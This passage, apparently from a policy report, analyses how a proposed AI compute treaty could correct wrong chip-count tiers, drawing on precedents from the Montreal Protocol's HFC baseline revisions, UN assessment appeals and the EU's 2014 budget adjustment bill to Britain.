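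The requests of 2025 mostly concerned HFC consumption from 2020 to 2022. A higher baseline is usually an advantage, because later cuts start from it. The Multilateral Fund also uses baseline data when it approves projects and sets funding levels, according to the Ozone Secretariat's report of July 2025. A government therefore typically has to prove that it imported more than it first reported, and it can do this with invoices. Under an AI treaty, State A would usually want to show that it has fewer chips than estimated, and invoices cannot prove that chips never arrived. It would have to rely on resale records and a full count at its known sites.

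Armenia wanted to raise its HFC baseline figures. It explained that its customs service had no records of goods from the Eurasian Economic Union, which is a single customs territory, and that some buyers had ordered HFCs online without formal paperwork. Its only new evidence in July 2025 was one importer's invoice, which covered 33 of the 249 tonnes it wanted to add for one of the years. The Committee found this insufficient.

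Armenia had asked for confidentiality, so the Secretariat didn't circulate the invoice in advance, though members could request a copy. Some members thought that hiding the importer's name would be enough to protect confidentiality, but their main complaint was that Armenia had nothing to support the other 216 tonnes.

The Committee treated other countries' gaps differently:

| Country | Evidence for the new figures | Result in 2025 |
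|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Invoices for the whole revision | Approved |
| Guinea | At first, invoices for about 90% of the 2020 figure and half of the figures for 2021 and 2022 | Sent back in July, approved later in the year |
| Vanuatu | Papers from some importers and a letter from its ozone office, after an earthquake had cost some companies their records | Approved |
| Tuvalu | A survey of importers and a letter from its ozone office, with invoices missing | Approved |
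| Armenia | One invoice for 33 of 249 tonnes | Sent back in July and again later in the year |

Tuvalu succeeded with weaker documents than Guinea first offered. One of Tuvalu's importers had gone out of business, and Committee members said they appreciated the difficulty. The amounts were also tiny, at most the equivalent of 800 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Armenia's 249 tonnes would equal about 356,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide if they were all HFC-134a, a common refrigerant with 1,430 times the warming effect. The Committee didn't give size as a reason, but it is a good reason to accept weaker evidence. A panel on AI compute could likewise accept a letter about 300 chips at a university and require supporting documents for 30,000.

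The agency that issued Nigeria's import permits could not at first hand over customs data because of confidentiality policies, so Nigeria had to estimate from what end users reported. It got its revision only after importers supplied invoices. A party to an AI treaty should make sure that its domestic law lets its own officials obtain and pass on operators' inventories before it needs to challenge a figure.

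Requests commonly fail the first time. At its previous meeting, the Committee had found insufficient evidence for nine of the requests before it in July 2025. Seven of the nine succeeded in July, and the Cook Islands withdrew theirs. The chance to try again probably encouraged governments to look harder for their documents.

The Committee discussed Armenia's request at four meetings in a row. The last of these, later in 2025, left the case open, according to a list of recommendations kept by UNEP, the UN Environment Programme. The Committee invited Armenia to send more documents by 31 March 2026 or to ask for an independent verification that would include the baseline years. After a verification, Armenia could keep or revise its request. Somalia, whose request also failed for lack of evidence, had until the same date to send more.

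The Protocol can tolerate these delays without a strict time limit because the old figure stays in force, so Armenia gained nothing from each delay. In 2025 the Committee backed a request from Bosnia and Herzegovina to change a figure for 2009. Correcting a chip count sixteen years later would have little practical use, so an AI treaty should allow one resubmission within the same year. The offer of independent verification is worth copying, and counting chips at a few sites should take much less time than reconstructing three years of refrigerant imports.

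### Appeals against a UN bill

A UN member that thinks its assessment is based on a wrong figure can appeal to the Committee on Contributions. The member writes to the chair at least two weeks before the Committee's yearly session. The Committee then advises the General Assembly.

Three members appealed in 2024, and all objected to the exchange rate used to convert their income into dollars. The percentages below are the Committee's calculations for 2025 to 2027, from the same UN report.

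| Member | Committee's decision | Share of the budget, 2022–2024 | New share | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Inflation-adjusted rate, though it had asked for a different one | 0.371% | 0.386% | +4% |
| Lebanon | Inflation-adjusted rate | 0.036% | 0.022% | −39% |
| Libya | Appeal refused, market rate kept | 0.018% | 0.040% | +122% |

Iran sent a deputy foreign minister to argue for the exchange rate the UN uses for its own operations there. The Committee agreed that the market rate distorted Iran's income, but chose a replacement that gave a higher income than Iran's preferred rate. One member sided with Iran. So a state that proves an estimate wrong might not have its own figure accepted, which seems right. If State A shows that the technical body used the wrong overhead for cooling, the panel should recalculate with the correct overhead rather than adopt State A's total.

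Libya's share more than doubled, adding about $220,000 to its bill for every billion dollars of budget. The Committee explained briefly that it found no reason to depart from the general criteria it applies to other members.

The letters may not have achieved much. The Committee runs a statistical test on every member to find dollar incomes that have grown unusually fast or slowly and currencies that seem badly over- or undervalued. The test had flagged Iran, Lebanon and five others, but not Libya. Venezuela was also on the list and got a replacement rate, although the report records no appeal from it that year.

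A test that covers every country also protects those that cannot send a deputy foreign minister to New York to appeal to the Committee, even if appeals may seem a formality. The technical body could offer the same protection for compute by checking every state's figure each year against power use and trading partners' records, and making corrections that favour a state even if nobody has complained.

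The Committee did not enforce its deadline strictly. It considered a late letter from Libya, dated 21 May, thirteen days before the session opened on 3 June. Iran sent a follow-up letter when the session was more than half over. This leniency did little harm with three appeals, but a panel with thirty would need to be stricter.

The bigger weakness is that states rarely get the chance to appeal. The Assembly normally revises its three-year scale early only if members' relative capacity to pay has clearly changed a great deal. The UN report on the June 2017 session, which fell in the middle of a scale period, has no section on appeals, even though the Committee had plenty of uncertain data that year. The Committee's statisticians had needed to estimate the 2015 income of 48 countries, but in most cases they could start from official GDP figures. The Committee also noted that governments' later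 revisions to their figures would have produced "significantly different results" from the scale already in force.

A member whose income was poorly estimated can go on paying according to that estimate for years. Chip counts go out of date much faster than income figures, so State A should be able to challenge its tier every July.

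## Correcting the tier when verified figures arrive

A successful challenge in July gives State A the right tier for the year ahead, but by then it may have spent two years in the wrong one. Once inspectors have counted its chips, the parties must decide whether to change those years too. They could adopt one of four rules:

- **No reopening.** The tier stands until the end of the period it was set for, even if everyone knows it is wrong.
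- **Correction from now on.** The tier changes when the verified figure arrives, and past years stay as they were.
- **Full retroactive correction.** The parties recalculate every year in which the tier was wrong, however long ago.
- **Retroactive correction within a fixed period.** The parties recalculate past years only back to a limit, such as two or four years.

### UN scales and IMF quotas

The UN General Assembly doesn't seem ever to have changed an old scale of assessments because better income data arrived. Rule 160 of its *Rules of procedure* makes such a change unlikely. Once the Assembly has fixed a scale, the rule bars any general revision for at least three years unless there have clearly been "substantial changes in relative capacity to pay". On a literal reading, this exception doesn't cover a government that discovers it miscounted its income for 2018, because the correction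 doesn't change its capacity to pay.

Better data therefore count only in the next scale. When the Committee on Contributions prepared the scale for 2025 to 2027, it had revised figures for earlier years from several countries, according to the UN report on its 2024 session. Some were official figures that replaced estimates used in the previous scale.

By then the corrected year also counts for less. Income in 2018 fell in both the three-year and the six-year average behind the 2022–2024 scale, so it made up about a quarter of the calculation. For 2025–2027 it falls only in the six-year average and makes up about a twelfth. If a government had overstated its 2018 income by 12%, the error would have raised its measured income by about 3% for three years of bills, and the correction would prevent an overstatement of only about 1% in the next three.

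Leaving a scale unchanged when figures are revised is hard on the member concerned, but it protects the others. The percentages have to add up to 100, so the other members would have to pay for any refund. Most statistics offices also revise each annual estimate of national income over three years, as the UN report on the 2009 session noted, and an Assembly that reopened its scales for every revision would never finish one.

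Some Committee members would like to recalculate the scale every year, an idea the Committee first considered in 1997. This would in effect correct the scale for future years only. They argue that countries hit by war or natural disaster would benefit soonest, because new data would count almost at once. Opponents say that governments need to know their dues when they write their budgets, and that the Assembly would have to approve a scale every year. These objections are weaker for an AI treaty, which has to publish new tiers every year anyway.

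The IMF hardly faces this question, because a member's quota changes only by vote and with that member's consent. Better data change only the member's calculated share, the next time the staff run the formula, as happened with Somalia. The IMF seems never to have reopened a past quota because its data were wrong.

### Corrected and missing data under the Montreal Protocol

Decision VI/5, which set the two-year limit on temporary Article 5 status, also has four paragraphs on what happens once the data arrive. In the Ozone Secretariat text, one lets a party correct the figures it has filed for a given year if it attaches an explanatory note, but the correction doesn't change the party's class for that year.

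The parties applied this rule to Brunei Darussalam in 1997. Its revised data for 1994 showed consumption per head below the limit for Article 5. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/33*, the parties noted the new figure but recalled that a country keeps its class for a year whose data are later corrected, so Brunei remained outside Article 5 for 1994.

Malta and Bahrain had fared better in 1993, before this rule existed. The parties had put both on the list of countries that pay into the Multilateral Fund. In March 1993 Malta sent in data proving that it had qualified for Article 5 in 1991 and 1992, according to an Ozone Secretariat paper for that year's meeting. Bahrain's complete data for 1991 showed that it had qualified that year too. *Decision V/4*, on the UN-backed treaty portal InforMEA, records that the parties reclassified both countries from 1991. The correction was fully retroactive,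 though it had to cover only two years.

Decision VI/5 kept part of this leniency. If a developing country starts outside Article 5 and later qualifies, it no longer has to pay into the Fund, but the parties urge it not to ask the Fund to finance its national programme. They make an exception if the original classification rested on incomplete data and complete data prove it wrong. The exception presumably lifts only that request, since it would make little sense to restore a country's duty to contribute because it had proved an error.

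Together these provisions can favour a country that files nothing over one that files carelessly. A country that sends a wrong figure cannot change its class for that year. One that sends nothing may later be able to show that its first classification was a mistake, so a government unsure of its numbers might do better to wait. An AI treaty should treat a country that files a wrong figure in good faith at least as well as one that files nothing.

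The decision also disregards contributions that a reclassified country still owes for the years in which it now counts as an Article 5 country, but it doesn't mention contributions already paid. If two countries each owed $100,000 for such a year and only one paid before the parties reclassified both, only the country that hadn't paid would get relief under the text. An AI treaty could avoid this by holding the extra payments of every provisionally classified state in the blocked account proposed for challenges.

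Projects that the Fund approved during temporary status keep their money even if later data put the country outside Article 5, but the country can't get new projects while it is outside. This seems sensible, because a ministry can't easily return a grant it has already spent on new equipment, and fear of having to repay it would be a reason not to finish counting.

### The EU's bill to Britain in 2014

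The European Union corrects its members' payments for several years after they are made. Each state pays part of the EU budget in proportion to its gross national income. Officials estimate that income every May, compare the estimate with newer data in the autumn, and charge or refund the difference (Wired-Gov, *Revision of Member States' GNI Contribution*, 2014, apparently a reprinted European Commission note). A year's figures normally become final after about four years, but officials can keep particular points open for longer.

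In 2014 the EU closed a large backlog of these open points at once. Its budget commissioner, Jacek Dominik, said this was why the payment adjustments were unusually large, according to The Parliament Magazine's *EU budget commissioner defends payment adjustments*. The recalculation went back to 2002 for most states and to 1995 for Greece, because exceptions to the time limit had kept those years open. The European Court of Auditors (2013) had described the income data for 2002 to 2007 as definitive since 2012, but that evidently did not close the points officials had held open.

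Britain's revised statistics showed a larger economy than it had reported. The main reason was a change in how statisticians measured the not-for-profit sector, according to Full Fact's *Why the UK is being asked to pay £1.7 billion*. France and Germany got money back. A letter from HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, gives the sums behind the British bill:

| Step | Billion euros |
|---|---|
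| Extra contributions for past years | 3.6 |
| Britain's share when the EU redistributed the extra money among all members | −1.5 |
| Bill that Britain objected to | 2.1 |
| Britain's long-standing rebate, applied to the extra contributions | −1.0 |
| Net cost | 1.1 |

The Commission sent out its calculations on 17 October and asked for payment on 1 December, 45 days later. Prime Minister David Cameron objected loudly at a summit on 24 October. One of his ministers told MPs on the European Scrutiny Committee that Britain would not pay £1.7 billion, or "a sum anything like that", on 1 December.

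Dominik called the adjustment a purely technical exercise and threatened penalties for late payment. According to Agence Europe's *Dominik surprised at Cameron's outburst*, he put the extra charge at about €300 million a year, out of a British contribution of some €17 billion. Over twelve years, that adds up to the gross €3.6 billion. The error was less than 2% a year, but it became a diplomatic crisis because Britain was billed for the whole amount at once.

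Finance ministers settled the matter in November by changing the payment date. *Council Regulation (EU, Euratom) No 1377/2014* allowed a state to ask to pay by the following September if its own adjustment exceeded two months of its normal contributions. All states could do so if the adjustments together exceeded half a month of the whole EU's normal contributions. Seven states, including France and Italy, asked for a delay, according to Agence Europe's *More time for payment of additional contributions*. Britain paid in July and September 2015.

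The Chancellor, George Osborne, claimed to have halved the bill. The House of Commons Treasury Committee (2015) found no support for this in the published information, because EU law already provided for the rebate he was counting. It considered the interest-free delay in payment the real achievement. Cameron's government had some reason to complain about 45 days' notice of such a large bill. It had much less reason to be surprised, because the Treasury had known since May 2014 that revisions could change contributions as far back as 1995.

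A permanent reform followed in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2016/804* (2016). It gave states more time between notice and payment, and had the EU redistribute the extra money immediately. Under its preamble, an ordinary revision within the four-year cycle carries no interest, however large. But a state owes interest on any resulting increase if officials notify it of a problem with its data and it misses their deadline for sending a correction.

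An AI treaty could copy this distinction, because it depends on a missed deadline and nobody has to judge the government's motives. The treaty should also set an end date for every open point. Otherwise a two-year limit on corrections could stretch to twelve years, as the EU's four-year limit did.

### What can be undone

The parties can repair a mistake about money even years later. Other consequences of a wrong tier are harder to reverse:

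| Consequence | What the parties can do afterwards |
|---|---|
| Dues too low or too high | Charge or refund the difference |
| Reports not filed | Ask operators for the records, if they still have them |
| Inspections missed | Inspect late, though inspectors see only what is there now |
| A needless inspection | Repay the host's costs, but not erase what inspectors saw |
| Chips delivered | Very little, since the buyer owns them |
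| A data centre built elsewhere because of the tier | Very little |
| AI models trained | Nothing reliable, since anyone with a copy can keep it |

The last row is the most worrying. At full rated speed, 120,000 H100s can do 10^24 operations, the training limit in the If Anyone Builds It draft, in about 2.3 hours, or about 7,500 times in two years. In practice they would complete far fewer training runs, but even one could produce a model that its owner copies to another country overnight, and billing State A later would not recover it.

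The parties could therefore accept a rough provisional answer on money and correct it later, but they need protection against the irreversible consequences as soon as a figure is missing. The split default provides some of this protection by letting inspectors in before anyone knows the true number. Exporters could also hold large shipments to a state without a usable figure until inspectors finish counting. But a company that waits six months for chips may lose customers to a rival, so exporters should release the chips if the technical body takes longer than promised.

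States also need protection in case they are provisionally placed in too high a tier. Inspectors who visit a state in a provisional tier should report only chip counts and dates to the technical body, and keep information about the operator's customers and building plans out of the file.

### If State A has 120,000 H100-equivalents

State A had 30,000 H100-equivalents at its last verified count. It then missed two annual counts and spent the two following years in Tier 1. Inspectors now confirm that it had 120,000 on the second missed count day, so it belongs in Tier 2.

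Tier 2 would have required 3 more units a year from State A, including 1 for reports and inspections. For simplicity, the other 2 are treated as money. If State A belonged in Tier 2 for both years, it underpaid by 4 units. It also avoided 2 units' worth of reports and inspections, and it can make up only part of these.

The count for the second year doesn't show which tier State A belonged in during the first. If its stock doubled each year, it had 60,000 H100-equivalents on the first missed count day and belonged in Tier 1, so it owes only 2 units. If 90,000 arrived in a single shipment before that day, it owes 4. Inspectors can use delivery records and installation logs to determine which happened. If State A has none, the technical body would have to rely on exporters' records.

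The table shows what the four rules would mean for State A if it belonged in Tier 2 throughout.

| Rule | Money owed for the past | Tier from now on |
|---|---|---|
| No reopening | Nothing | Tier 1 until the current period ends, then Tier 2 |
| Correction from now on | Nothing | Tier 2 |
| Full retroactive correction | 4 units | Tier 2 |
| Retroactive correction within one year | 2 units | Tier 2 |

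Not reopening the classification is the worst of these options for compute. If tiers were fixed for three years, like the UN scale, a state with a confirmed Tier 2 stock could go another year without the checks meant for it. Correcting the tier only for the future solves that problem but lets State A keep what it saved, which shows every other state that not reporting for two years saves 4 units.

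Full retroactive correction removes the saving, but it means no year is ever closed. If one country found an old invoice, the parties might have to recalculate everyone's dues for a decade. A two-year limit on corrections seems about right. Under the one-year limit and single extension suggested earlier, a state could hold a provisional tier for at most two years, so the parties could correct any lawful provisional period in full. The EU's four-year limit suits national income figures, which statisticians keep revising, but a chip count with serial numbers rarely needs a second revision.

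State A should also be able to pay in instalments, because the four units it owes equal its entire burden for a normal year in Tier 2. That is a far heavier bill, in proportion, than Britain's was.

### If State A has 70,000 H100-equivalents

Now suppose the technical body had estimated State A's stock at 80,000, raised the estimate to 106,000 to allow for uncertainty, and put the state in Tier 2 for two years. Inspectors then confirm that the stock is 70,000. State A belonged in Tier 1, so it has paid 4 units too much and borne another 2 units' worth of unnecessary reports and visits.

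Past years are easier to settle when the verified figure is low. National stocks usually grow, so if State A has 70,000 now, it probably had no more than that a year ago. The technical body only needs to check that no large shipment left the country in the meantime. A high figure today is much weaker evidence of what a state had last year.

If the classification could not be reopened, State A would get nothing back and could remain in Tier 2 until the next list. Correcting the tier only for the future would move State A to Tier 1 but would not return the 4 units it had overpaid. Full retroactive correction would return all 4, and retroactive correction limited to one year would return 2.

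A refund seems fair because the parties chose the uplift, which moves many states to a higher tier needlessly, and those states shouldn't have to pay for that choice. They should probably also be reimbursed for the cost of hosting inspectors, such as staff time and translation, because a sum that is small for the treaty is noticeable to a ministry with two officials.

Such refunds would be common. If the technical body promoted twenty states at the 25% cut-off, about fifteen would turn out to belong in Tier 1, and the treaty would owe them 30 units for each year. If it had already spent the money, the other parties would get a surprise bill like Britain's. The blocked account helps here too, because it would still hold the money when the counts came in.

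Refunding everyone would weaken the default tier. Suppose State A could easily have filed but didn't bother. If it knows it will get its money back as soon as it files, staying silent under a full Tier 2 default costs it only 1 unit a year instead of 3, apart from the wait. A state that could have filed should therefore get no refund for the time before it sent in a usable declaration. A state should get a full refund if it was at war, or if it filed on time and the technical body got the estimate wrong.

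### Late reporters and back-charges

Under full retroactive correction, a government that is late but honest owes more the longer it waits to report. If State A actually has 120,000 H100-equivalents and says nothing, its arrears grow by 2 units a year, which may lead its finance minister to put off reporting for another year.

Suppose State A has been silent for two years and is deciding whether to file. If it files now, it pays 2 units more this year than it would in Tier 1, plus whatever back-charge the treaty sets. If it stays silent, inspectors have a one-in-five chance of finding the chips this year. If they do, it pays the full arrears of 6 units and a fine. The table compares three back-charges for states that come forward voluntarily, over one year only.

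| Back-charge for coming forward | Cost of filing now | Fine needed to make silence more expensive | Gain from planning two silent years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both years | 6 | More than 24 | 0 |
| One year | 4 | More than 14 | 2 |
| None | 2 | More than 4 | 4 |

Forgiving all arrears makes it easy to persuade a silent government to file, but it also lets other governments escape the Tier 2 burden for two years. Charging arrears for both years gives no state a reason to start hiding chips, but getting a state that is already hiding them to file then takes a fine equal to six years' Tier 2 burden. Governments would probably not agree to a fine that large. Charging one year's arrears is a reasonable compromise, and the cap on years without a filing would stop a state from benefiting repeatedly from the forgiven year.

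Honest late reporters need some protection, but other states with the same stock paid on time and would be right to object if a latecomer paid nothing. An honest late reporter should owe no interest or fine and have at least a year to pay. A state that admitted technicians should owe nothing for any period in which the technical body failed to send them, and the parties could vote to waive the arrears of a state at war.

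A state that conceals its chips should lose all of this. The difficulty is to define concealment so that a disorganised ministry doesn't fall under it by accident. Two acts seem clear enough:

- A state files a declaration that leaves out a site its own officials had licensed or inspected.
- It refuses a dated visit to a named site, and inspectors later find that the site held undeclared chips when it refused.

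A refusal alone isn't enough evidence, and the technical body should have to meet the "clear and convincing" standard, as it would for any fine. Carelessness falls between these acts and honest lateness. Careless governments could owe both years' arrears, plus interest if they missed a specific deadline. Under the EU's rule, interest starts in June of the year after the deadline.

The two-year limit on corrections should not protect a state that conceals its chips. Otherwise, a government could avoid correction by keeping them hidden for two years. Similarly, British tax authorities can normally go back four years for an innocent mistake, six for a careless one and twenty for a deliberate one.

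The EU's interest rate on late payments is one guide to what to charge. It starts at 2.5 percentage points above a base rate and rises by a quarter of a point for each month of delay, with the higher rate applying to the whole period. After some very old debts had produced extreme bills, the Council capped the total margin above the base rate at 16 points, which a debtor reaches after four and a half years.

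If State A hid a Tier 2 stock for six years, it would owe 12 units of arrears. At the capped rate, simple interest on the oldest 2 units would add almost 2 more, even with a base rate of zero. To charge State A, the technical body would have to show when the chips arrived, and State A's operators would be unlikely to volunteer their records. Exporters should therefore have to keep delivery records for much longer than the two years needed for ordinary corrections.
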